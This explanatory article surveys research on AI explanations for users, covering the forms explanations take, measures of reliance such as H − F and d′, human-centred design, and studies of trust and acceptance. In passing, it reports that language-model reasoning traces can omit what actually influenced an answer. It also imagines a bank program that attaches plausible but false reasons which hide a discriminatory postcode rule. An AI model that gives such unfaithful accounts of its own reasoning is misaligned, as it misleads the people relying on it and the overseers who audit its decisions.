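# Human-friendly explanations of AI: whether they improve understanding, and how they change users' attitudes

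## What AI explanations are and how their effects are measured

An AI explanation is anything that accompanies an AI system's output and is meant to tell a person why the system produced it. Explanations appear next to credit scores, readings of medical images, product recommendations and, increasingly, chatbot answers. The field that designs and tests them is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of its work aims at explanations that suit ordinary human reasoning, such as a short list of reasons, a comparable case or a few lines of text. It is an empirical question whether these help people understand the system better or only make them feel more warmly towards it. Answering it requires clear definitions, because researchers have used the same few terms for quite different things.

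### One loan decision, explained five ways

An imaginary bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to label loan applications "approve" or "refuse". The classifier learned from the records of past borrowers. One applicant earns £28,000 a year, owes £9,000 elsewhere, has missed two payments in the past year and has held the same job for six years. The classifier gives the application a refusal score of 74 out of 100, compared with 30 for the average applicant, and outputs "refuse". The bank could explain this output to its loan officer in at least five ways.

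| Form of explanation | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Missed payments 30, other debts 18, years in job 12, income 8 |
| Feature attribution | Missed payments +30, other debts +18, income +8, years in job −12 |
| Similar past case | The file of an earlier applicant with two missed payments and similar debts, who failed to repay |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of £41,000 the answer would change to 'approve'." |
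| Sentence of text | "Two missed payments and existing debts outweighed a steady job." |

Feature importance scores show how much each factor mattered but not in which direction, so an officer who saw only that row might think that six years in one job had counted against the applicant. Feature attribution shows the direction with plus and minus signs. In this example, adding the four signed scores to the average of 30 gives the result of 74. With the similar case, the officer has to work out which similarities matter. The counterfactual gives the applicant something to aim for but omits the missed payments, which had the largest effect. The sentence is the quickest to read but doesn't include the size of any effect.

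These five explanations therefore give different information. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a way of sorting explanations by the question they address: why, why not, what if, or how to. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier made a mistake needs a different row of the table from someone who wants a loan next year.

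All five explanations are local, meaning each concerns a single output. A global explanation would describe the classifier as a whole, for instance by ranking the factors across all applicants. All five could also be post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the output exists. The bank could have avoided needing a post-hoc explanation by using a points table that an officer can add up by hand.

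Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce another form of explanation called a reasoning trace, which is text that many models generate before they answer. For example, a user might ask how much a borrower repays in total on £6,000 over two years at 8% simple interest. The trace gives one year's interest as £480 and two years' interest as £960, then adds £960 to £6,000 to reach the answer, £6,960. A reader can check every step with a calculator, which nobody can do with the loan scores. The trace can also influence the answer because it comes first, whereas a model asked "why?" afterwards generates new text. However, the trace may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, and experimenters have found traces that omit what influenced it.

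### Interpretability, understandability and faithfulness

Suppose the bank's classifier had learned from its training data to refuse everyone from certain postcodes, but a separate program, built to write plausible reasons, still attached the sentence about missed payments and debts. Any loan officer could understand that sentence, but it would be false as an account of how the classifier decided. A simple test would show this, because changing the missed payments in the file from two to none would leave the output at "refuse", while changing only the postcode would switch it to "approve".

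Understandability is how easily a person can grasp an explanation, whether or not it is true. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what produced the output. The explanation in the example is easy to understand but not at all faithful. Interpretability is how well a person can follow how the system arrives at its outputs, either from the system's own structure or from an explanation. The officer wrongly believes that she can follow the system. A printout of every number inside the classifier would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it.

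Faithfulness is also separate from whether the output is right. The applicant from the wrong postcode may really be a poor risk. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes work by Morrison and colleagues that treats the correctness of a prediction and of its explanation as independent, so either can be right when the other is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues note that authors often use "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, make the same complaint about "interpretability" and "explainability". Following a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, they define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model's behaviour in terms that people easily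 understand. Taken literally, this definition does not require an explanation to be true, so the false sentence about missed payments might satisfy it. Their definition of "explainability" requires an explanation to be both accurate and easy to understand. Zachary Lipton, in a 2018 essay, doubted that "interpretability" has a single meaning. He divided it into transparency, which concerns the model's own workings, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what one can extract from a model after training. A claim that a method "improves interpretability" therefore means little unless one knows which of these meanings its author intended.

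### Explanations and mental shortcuts

A heuristic is a mental shortcut for making a judgement from a few cues instead of all the evidence. People use heuristics constantly, and often well. A loan officer with forty files to review may look at missed payments first and read the rest of a file only when that record is unclear. If missed payments predict default, she loses little accuracy and saves a lot of time.

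When designers say that an explanation fits the way people think, they could mean that it gives people the information they need to take a sound mental shortcut. For example, a list that accurately ranks the factors behind an output, with missed payments at the top, shows the loan officer at once what mattered most to the output. If she knows that the bank recorded those missed payments by mistake, she can reject the output.

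But an explanation can also persuade users by its appearance, regardless of what it says about the applicant. Users may see a detailed panel, assume that detailed work usually comes from competent sources, and conclude that the output is probably right. A false sentence would then persuade them as well as a true one, and a chart with numbers to two decimal places might persuade them more.

The same list of factors can give a person a useful cue and also make the AI seem competent, so it is hard to separate the two effects by asking her. Her behaviour is more informative. If the explanation supplies a useful cue, she should accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. If it only makes the AI seem competent, she should accept more of both. Another test is to show people a sham explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment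 by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which one condition paired the machine's verdict with random heatmap highlighting that carried no information about the verdict. If random highlighting influences people as much as real highlighting does, the content of the explanation is not what influenced them.

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

Suppose the officer has worked with the explanations for a month and the bank wants to know how they affected her. It could ask her to rate her understanding of the system from 1 to 7, which measures felt understanding. To measure tested understanding, it could have her predict the classifier's output for each of twenty new applications, a test known as forward simulation, or ask her which change to an application would flip the output. It could measure her trust with a questionnaire, and her reliance by counting how many of the classifier's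 outputs she accepted.

These four do not necessarily change together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as an action. In its example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance.

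People's stated reliance on an AI system can differ from their behaviour. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed the system's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the explanations tended to report higher reliance, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance. These correlations do not show which came first, but a researcher who had only the questionnaire might have counted the explanations a success and the evidence a failure, without knowing whether anybody had judged the outputs well.

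Questionnaires remain common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included subjective measures, most often confidence, trust, usefulness or understanding. All 22 also measured behaviour, but only because the review excluded experiments that didn't. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Results also depend on who takes part and what task they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanations in their real jobs, as when loan officers assess real files. In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary participants do a simplified version of the task. A functionally grounded evaluation has no participants, and the researcher instead computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in the explanation. Most of the behavioural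 evidence comes from human-grounded evaluations. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. A crowd worker who judges loan files for a small payment lacks a loan officer's knowledge and reasons to be careful, so applying results from such experiments to banks and hospitals requires caution.

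### Telling correct outputs from wrong ones

An explanation could best serve people who have to act on an AI's outputs by helping them tell the correct outputs from the wrong ones. Discrimination measures how well a person does this. It is H − F, where H is the share of correct outputs the person accepts and F is the share of wrong outputs the person accepts. It equals 1 for someone who accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one, and 0 for someone who accepts both kinds at the same rate, whether low or high. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, so F is also the rate of overreliance.

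Judgement accuracy is a different quantity. Let p be the AI's own accuracy, and suppose that there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong output means giving the right answer. The person is right after accepting a correct output, which happens in a share pH of all cases, and after rejecting a wrong one, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − F). Hence

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

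Accuracy and discrimination can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. The AI is right on 80 of 100 items, and a user judges all 100 outputs, once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| H | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination, H − F | 0.25 | 0.15 |
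| Judgement accuracy | 70% | 80% |

The ten-point rise in accuracy comes entirely from the user accepting more outputs. The user gained 16 right answers by accepting more correct outputs and lost 6 by accepting more wrong ones. A person who accepted everything without looking at the items would also score 80%, with a discrimination of zero. A paper that reported only the rise in accuracy could still claim that explanations improve decisions.

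Following the AI every time is sensible if it is better than the person and its errors are undetectable, and Schemmer and colleagues say as much about purely random errors. But the gain in accuracy from following the AI more often depends on the AI staying accurate. If H and F stay as in the table and p varies, the change in the user's accuracy is 0.2p − 0.3(1 − p), which is positive only when the AI is right more than 60% of the time. If the AI were right half the time, the same explanations would lower the same user's accuracy from 62.5% to 57.5%. Better discrimination is a more reliable benefit, because a person who has it can catch some of the errors when the system starts to fail.

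Schoeffer and colleagues supply a baseline, the accuracy expected from a person who accepts a given share of outputs but can't tell correct ones from wrong ones. The user without explanations accepts 70 outputs of 100. Blind acceptance at that rate would give 62% accuracy, and the user's actual accuracy is 70%, which is 8 points higher. With explanations, the user accepts 92 outputs. Blind acceptance would then give 75.2%, and the actual accuracy is 80%, only 4.8 points higher. This gain over blind acceptance equals 2p(1 − p)(H − F), so for a given AI it rises and falls with discrimination.

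Other measures give different results for the same user. Schoeffer and colleagues also define a quality score, Q, which shows where a person's accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible at that rate of acceptance. The possible range is 50% to 90% without explanations and 72% to 88% with them. The user's accuracy is exactly in the middle both times, so Q is 0.5 in each case. Berger and colleagues use d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise. It converts H and F into positions on a bell curve before subtracting, which gives extra weight to changes near the ends of the scale. With the invented figures, d′ rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

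So the user's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones fell, stayed the same or improved, depending on the formula. All three results are valid. H − F measures the practical difference in how the person treats correct and wrong outputs, while d′ estimates an underlying sensitivity, which requires assumptions about bell curves. When a person accepts nearly everything, the choice of formula can determine a study's main conclusion. It is safest for experimenters to publish H and F themselves, so that readers can see that the user accepted 16 wrong outputs instead of 10.

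Real data show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning acceptance of correct advice and rejection of wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study detected no difference between the explanations' effects on acceptance of correct advice and of wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as better discrimination between the two. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task. It calculates separately how much they lose by following the AI too often or too seldom and how much they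 lose by failing to tell cases apart.

### Whether the advice changed anyone's mind

Schemmer and colleagues emphasise a weakness of H and F. These measures do not distinguish people who accept a correct output because they recognise it as correct from people who already held the same opinion. They also do not distinguish a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of an AI's wrong output from one who would have made the same mistake alone, though the difference matters morally.

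One way to measure reliance on AI advice, which dates back to *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), is to have people answer, see the advice, then answer again. This method excludes cases where the first answer matches the advice and calculates two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer.

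This example adds invented first answers for the user without explanations. On the 80 items where the AI was right, the user had already chosen the same answer 50 times and disagreed 30 times, then switched to the AI's answer in 10 of those 30. Relative AI reliance is therefore 10 out of 30, or 0.33. On the 20 items where the AI was wrong, the user had already made the same mistake 6 times and been right 14 times, then switched to the AI's answer in 4 of those 14. Relative self-reliance is therefore 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Of the 10 wrong outputs the table counts as accepted, only 4 involved the user changing a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

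These invented ratios are close to those found in experiments. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, in tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. People in these experiments were therefore more likely to reject correct advice than to overrely on wrong advice. Berger and colleagues compute their d′ from disagreements alone, so it can't be compared with a figure computed from all outputs.

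Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking for a first answer because people may cling to it, and because in many real settings nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's output appears. This tendency to cling to a first answer may partly explain the stubbornness in the pooled data. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure with two or more steps.

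The studies agree less on what to calculate afterwards. Ten of the 22 used simple rates of overreliance and underreliance, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that assesses whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. Sixteen reported accuracy, which cannot by itself show whether people relied on the AI when they should have.

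Nearly all of these measures also assume that an output is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. These assumptions suit loan decisions but fit chatbot answers much less well, since an answer may contain four true sentences and an invented fifth. Raees and Papangelis count measures of reliance on such outputs among the least explored parts of the field.

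## The view that explanations should follow the way people reason

Measures such as H − F can show whether an explanation helped, but not what it should contain. One approach is to copy how people explain things to one another. The computer scientist Tim Miller made the best-known case for this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. He thought that people who build a model are poor judges of what a lay user would find useful, because they know the model best. He also expected the findings about human explanation to apply to machines, because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the sort of explanation a person would give.

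### How people explain things to one another

People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. His example is an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods. Someone who asks why it labeled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle" needs to hear only how the two differ, so the program answers that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. If the question is why "bee" instead of "fly", the answer has to mention the stinger or the extra pair of wings, because both insects have six legs.

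A designer who accepts this has to find out or guess the user's foil, then show how the actual case differs from it. The signed scores for the loan applicant compare him with the average applicant, but he may want to know why the bank approved his brother and not him.

Any event also has many causes, but people name only one or two when they explain it. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises psychological research on how people choose them. In explaining a car crash, people tend to mention an unexpected lane change but not that the car was doing 75 mph on a highway. They also favour causes that somebody could have changed, such as the driver's drinking. An AI explanation that followed this pattern would rank factors by how unusual or changeable they are, as well as by their effect on the output.

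Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A statistical generalisation leaves them asking why it holds. This makes it hard to explain classifiers satisfactorily, because they have often learned only statistical regularities. An explanation can give the cause of the classifier's output, but perhaps not the cause of the applicant's default.

Finally, people explain in conversation, and they adjust what they say to what they think the listener already believes. In Miller's invented dialogue, the user asks how the program identified eight legs, and it highlights them on the picture. The user then asks why the animal couldn't be an octopus, and learns that the program only sorts arthropods. A system that worked like this would have to take follow-up questions and keep track of what it had already told the user. Miller stipulates that the program is highly accurate,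 so his user never has to discover a wrong answer. His later proposal, that systems show evidence for and against each answer, deals more directly with errors.

Experiments on AI explanations give these principles only partial support. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to see a model's prediction alone, or with feature importance scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one alternative value, like the £41,000 income in the loan example, and an interval counterfactual gives a range. Only the intervals significantly improved understanding of the model compared with the prediction alone. Point counterfactuals are also contrastive, so contrast alone was evidently not enough to improve understanding. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) disputes that contrastive and selective explanations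 suit everyone. Its participants were less likely to express preferences about selective information when the decision was complex, such as a medical one. This evidence comes from open-ended answers, so it concerns people's preferences rather than the quality of their judgments.

### The pull of a simple explanation

People like simple explanations, such as those that name one cause, even when a more complicated one is more probable. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured the strength of this preference by asking students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease caused both symptoms, or two other diseases each caused one. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

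In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, 250 had a second disease, and 220 had a third. If the second and third diseases occur independently, about 750 × (250/750) × (220/750) = 73 aliens have both, which makes that pair roughly 1.5 times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 61% of the students chose the single disease. In the third experiment, 108 students saw individual aliens test positive or negative instead of reading totals.

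| Probability of one disease : probability of two | Chose one disease, totals on paper | Chose one disease, individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 39% | 41% |

The students did respond to the numbers. In the second experiment, Lombrozo found that as a group they behaved as if they had started out believing the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the other (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) and had then taken proper account of the evidence. For example, when the simple explanation was half as probable as the other, this gives odds of 4 × ½, or two to one in its favour, which matches the 67% who chose it.

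Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted what people remembered. Just under 7% of the aliens in the third experiment had the single disease. When the pair was twice as likely, students who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of the aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. When the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the effect was clear when Lombrozo analysed the two conditions together.

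The results imply that a short AI explanation will satisfy people, but may do so even when it is wrong. A loan officer who keeps reading that missed payments caused a refusal might also come to overestimate how many applicants miss payments. This last inference is speculative, because the students in these experiments did not use an AI, and they chose between rival explanations, whereas an AI usually offers only one.

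In the fourth experiment, Lombrozo told students that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and the share choosing the simple explanation fell to 17%, from 61% at the same odds without that figure. When students were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46% chose the simple explanation, which was not reliably different from 61%. So people will use a probability if they don't have to calculate it themselves, which qualifies Miller's advice to prefer causes.

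The preference for simplicity isn't universal either. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults. The preference was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, weaker when two causes had to act jointly to produce one effect, and reversed under a third causal arrangement. Both this paper and *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* measure simplicity by the number of causes left unexplained. By that count, "he lost his job, so he missed payments and borrowed more" is simpler than "he missed payments and borrowed more", although it is longer.

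### Short steps and limited attention

Another argument for short explanations is based on cognitive load rather than on what people find satisfying. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and with a panel of ten scores, they have to weigh all ten together. Lai and colleagues cite several studies in which users found common kinds of explanation distracting, slow or mentally demanding. Showing explanations also made tasks less satisfying for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Someone who finds an explanation too much work can just accept the output.

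The argument supports giving explanations in short, separate steps. In the earlier interest calculation, each line uses only the result of the line before, and a reader who finds a mistake can stop there. In a dense paragraph, she would first have to pick out the steps. Schröppel has tested this kind of structured reasoning on readers, and the CoAX study examined the reasoning strategies people apply to explanations.

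There is little direct evidence that less information helps. Paterakis and colleagues describe a study of 25 people in which removing irrelevant features from the task improved people's mental models, or their ideas of how the AI behaves. They also describe a study of 70 people that found no significant difference in performance between users given little information and users given a lot. Both samples are small. The two results would be consistent if the benefit came from removing irrelevant information rather than from brevity itself, but then someone has to decide what is irrelevant.

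### Why the reader's own knowledge matters

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) give a more formal reason to start from the human reader. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, they argue that an explanation can help someone catch a model's errors only if that person already knows something about the task.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the task boundary, the model boundary and model error. The task boundary divides cases by their true answers. In the bank example, it separates applicants who will repay from those who won't. The model boundary separates applicants the classifier approves from those it refuses. Model error consists of the cases where the two boundaries differ. A person can understand one of these without the others. Forward simulation tests understanding of the model boundary, while discrimination depends on understanding model error. They examined 32 papers and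 could classify every behavioural measure of understanding under one of the three.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Standard methods compute an explanation from the model and the case in front of it. The true answer plays no part in the computation.
2. The explanation therefore carries information about the model boundary. A person who hasn't yet seen the output can use it to predict the output better.
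3. Once the person has seen the output, nothing about it remains to predict. The open question is whether it is correct.
4. The same model and the same case give the same explanation whether the output is correct or not. A person who knows nothing about the task therefore can't use the explanation to tell.

Suppose a lender's screen labels its columns only "A" and "B". An applicant has A = 2, the classifier outputs "refuse", and the explanation is that any A of 2 or more leads to refusal. A newcomer can now predict that an applicant with A = 3 will also be refused. But A might be the number of missed payments or the number of times the letter E appears in the applicant's street name. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the newcomer has no reason to doubt either refusal. Once she sees the real column names, she can reject a refusal based on the street name.

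Chen and colleagues call the knowledge she uses there an intuition about relevance, or which factors ought to count. They also describe intuitions about mechanism, or how a factor ought to count. An officer might accept that income matters but object to a model that treats a higher income as a reason to refuse.

Explanations are also useless for this purpose when a person already knows the right answer, because she can see any error from the output alone. They can improve a person's judgement only if she knows something about the task but not everything, which is true of most loan officers and doctors.

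The result covers only explanations computed from the model alone. Chen and colleagues suggest adding facts about the model's errors, such as a note that it is right 90% of the time when it relies on a certain word. Even a low confidence score, which comes from the model, warns a novice only if the novice knows that low scores go with more errors, and somebody must have compared scores with true answers to find that out.

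Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers wrote the "AI" outputs and explanations themselves. For 106 participants, they renamed age and education "feature A" and "feature B". Those participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names.

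Much of that gap has little to do with explanations. Half of the outputs contradicted common sense, for example by giving a young person with a master's degree the lower income, and only people who could read the labels had reason to object. A more telling comparison involves the 70 participants who believed that education and age both raise income and that education matters more. They saw the same sensible outputs with different explanations. They agreed 90.7% of the time when the explanation pointed to education (127 of 140 judgements) and 83.6% of the time when it pointed to age (117 of 140). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small, and it shows that a mismatch with intuition makes people more doubtful, not that it makes them more accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It mostly illustrates the theorems,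 which rest on their logic and assumptions.

### Building human judgement into an explanation

If explanations work through what people know, a designer might collect some of that knowledge and put it into the explanation. Lai and colleagues did this with film reviews. They trained a language model to label reviews positive or negative, using only 200 examples so that it would make a fair number of mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time. They then used a standard method called LIME to find the ten words that had most influenced each label. These often included words such as "this" and "to", which express no opinion.

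To filter them, the researchers asked people to mark the words that mattered to the sentiment in ten reviews. They used these marks to train a small second model to predict which words in a new review a person would consider relevant. As a compromise, the display greyed out the rest instead of deleting them, because deleting them would have hidden part of what had influenced the model.

In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews, and those in the two selective conditions saw explanations filtered by their own markings. They reported understanding the model better and finding it more useful, but found the task more mentally demanding, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. People who had to think of relevant words unprompted gave only 11 on average, overwhelmingly positive, while people who critiqued the model's list endorsed 52.

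The second study, with 161 people, used the pooled judgements of earlier participants as the filter. With reviews drawn at random, half of them mislabelled by the model, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and acceptance of wrong labels fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. The published figures imply that acceptance of correct labels rose from 93.6% to 95.1%. Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, therefore rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so people got better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If they behaved the same way when the model erred at its natural rate, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%, a smaller gain because there would be fewer errors to catch.

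The pooled filter did not improve accuracy on the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first study, where the trend was slightly negative. Film reviews are also an easy case, because almost anyone can tell which words express an opinion. When the model was wrong, filtering raised the share of highlighted words that supported the true answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, so the display in effect included some of the panel's knowledge of the right answer. Lai and colleagues doubt that this would happen if the people supplying the judgements knew little about the task.

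### What a natural selection can hide

A filter built from what people find relevant could remove the evidence that something has gone wrong. For example, if a bank's classifier refuses everyone from certain postcodes, and the bank asks its loan officers which factors matter, they would list missed payments, debts and income. A filter trained on their answers would grey out the postcode or drop it, and the refusal would seem to the officers to rest on respectable reasons. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension between selectivity and faithfulness. They also observe that people explaining their reasoning rarely aim to help listeners find flaws in it, which seriously limits human explanation as a model for AI explanations.

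They reply that selection can serve other goals. A designer can select for "abnormality" by listing first the factors that would surprise the reader. To help someone find errors, they suggest asking which features the model should not use, then highlighting those features wherever they influenced an output. The postcode would then go to the top of the list. Lai and colleagues did not test this version, but others have since built explanations around the differences between person and model.

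In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. The user's own likely answer thus served as Miller's foil. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' later unaided decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, with no loss of accuracy during the task. This improvement in learning does not necessarily mean that people would catch more of the AI's mistakes.

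*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents ILIV-SHAP, a method that shows how each feature affects the value of the information an AI's prediction adds to what the person already has. People who saw it alongside SHAP, a common form of feature attribution, improved more over unaided human performance than people who saw SHAP alone or no explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly recommends that designers start with the low-effort step of watching people do the task without explanations, then choose explanations that supply what those people were missing.

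All of these methods depend on guessing correctly what the reader thinks, and a disagreement between the reader and the model does not show which is right. Chen and colleagues discuss a detector of fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of fakery. The word was informative in that dataset because hired writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people making things up tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people would still call the word irrelevant and distrust the output. An explanation that highlighted "Chicago" as surprising would have drawn readers' attention to the right word, but it would probably have led many of them to reject a correct answer.

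## The view that explanations mainly change attitudes

Other researchers study how explanations affect users' attitudes, including whether users trust the system more, think better of its results and want to keep using it. Much of this work builds on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to predict whether people would take up new software. Davis proposed that people intend to use a technology when they expect it to be useful and easy to use. AI researchers have added perceptions of trust, fairness and transparency to the model, and they usually measure all these perceptions with questionnaires.

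They disagree about whether a rise in trust is a benefit. Some say it is, because an accurate system helps nobody if doctors or loan officers ignore it. Others see it as persuasion, which could work just as well for a poor system. Suppose the bank attached the same kind of score panel to two classifiers, one right 90% of the time and the other 55%, and the officers' trust in each rose by one point on a seven-point scale. The first group could cite the good classifier to support its view, and the second could cite the bad one. An experiment that measures trust in only one system can't settle the disagreement, however large the rise.

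### How much the public wants interpretability

People with no expertise in AI say they want to be able to understand it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, 170 people read about twenty real uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that somebody could explain the system's decisions in non-technical terms, even if the system was accurate. The median answer was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read about systems that decide and half about systems that only advise, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons then gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68, where 3 meant "moderately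 important".

People seem to value interpretability partly for its own sake, or at least say that they do. If they wanted explanations only as a substitute for knowing whether a system is any good, they should care much less about them once they know how accurate it is. Nussberger and colleagues asked 261 people to rate the importance of interpretability for systems with stated accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and even at 90% the average was at least 3.72.

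In two further studies, participants had to trade interpretability against accuracy by moving a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that was "not at all explainable" and the reverse. On average they favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. An earlier group had attached most importance to interpretability in those same conditions.

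| Participants | What they rated | Effect of high stakes | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Importance of interpretability | +0.85 | +0.49 |
| 112 | Preference for interpretability over accuracy | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| 1,344, each seeing one version | Preference for interpretability over accuracy | −0.28 | −0.15 |

The preference for accuracy was modest. The published statistics imply that the average answer in both slider studies was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so many people must have leaned towards explainability. The effects of stakes and scarcity in the largest study were, in the paper's words, "extremely small", and the effect of scarcity was no longer significant in a follow-up that did not mention that scarcity could vary. The slider also favoured accuracy, because the alternative was an AI that was not at all accurate, which few people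 would have any use for, however well it explained itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may also have made it sound more important.

They also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people who found a joke recommender opaque avoided relying on it even though they knew it picked jokes more accurately than humans did. The two findings may be compatible. Someone can endorse accuracy as a policy for vaccines and still dislike taking advice from a system she can't follow. Also, people in the slider studies read each imaginary AI's accuracy on a label. Users of real systems often have no such figure and may infer accuracy from whatever else is on the screen, including the explanation.

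### Shin's model of explanation and trust

Donghee Shin, who studies media and algorithms, has tried to describe that inference in detail. *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) starts by distinguishing explainability from causability, which is how well an explanation conveys causes to a person. The setting is news recommendation, where an app might suggest an article on flood defences and add, "Because you read three articles about flooding this week." Shin's model has these paths.

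1. From causability to explainability. The reader can see how her own reading led to the suggestion, so she regards the system as explainable. A note about "high vector similarity" would also have given a reason, but most readers could not have turned it into a cause. Shin argues that causability therefore determines which parts of an explanation matter, and so what designers should explain.
2. From explainability to trust. Shin reports that explanations of why the system recommended certain articles generate trust, while causability gives users what the paper calls "emotional confidence".
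3. From fairness, accountability and transparency to trust. A reader who thinks that the app treats all political parties alike, or that somebody answers for its mistakes, trusts it more.
4. From trust to perceived performance and acceptance. The reader who trusts the app thinks that its suggestions are better and intends to keep using it.

Everything in this chain is a perception. Shin uses "causability" to mean the extent to which people feel they can understand the explanation, and people can feel that they understand a system when they don't. Perceived performance is likewise different from accuracy. If trust makes the flood article seem better chosen, the reader's opinion of the app has improved but its recommendations haven't. The first camp sees this as how a good system gains acceptance, while the second sees the fourth path as persuasion.

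Shin draws on the heuristic–systematic model, a theory from social psychology in which people judge a message either systematically, by weighing its content, or heuristically, by relying on a cue such as the speaker's title or the message's length. Both ways of judging can lead to the same trust rating. The reader of the flood explanation might check that she did read three such articles and consider whether that is a good reason for a fourth. Or she might notice that the app gives reasons, assume that a company that gives reasons has nothing to hide, and tap on the article.

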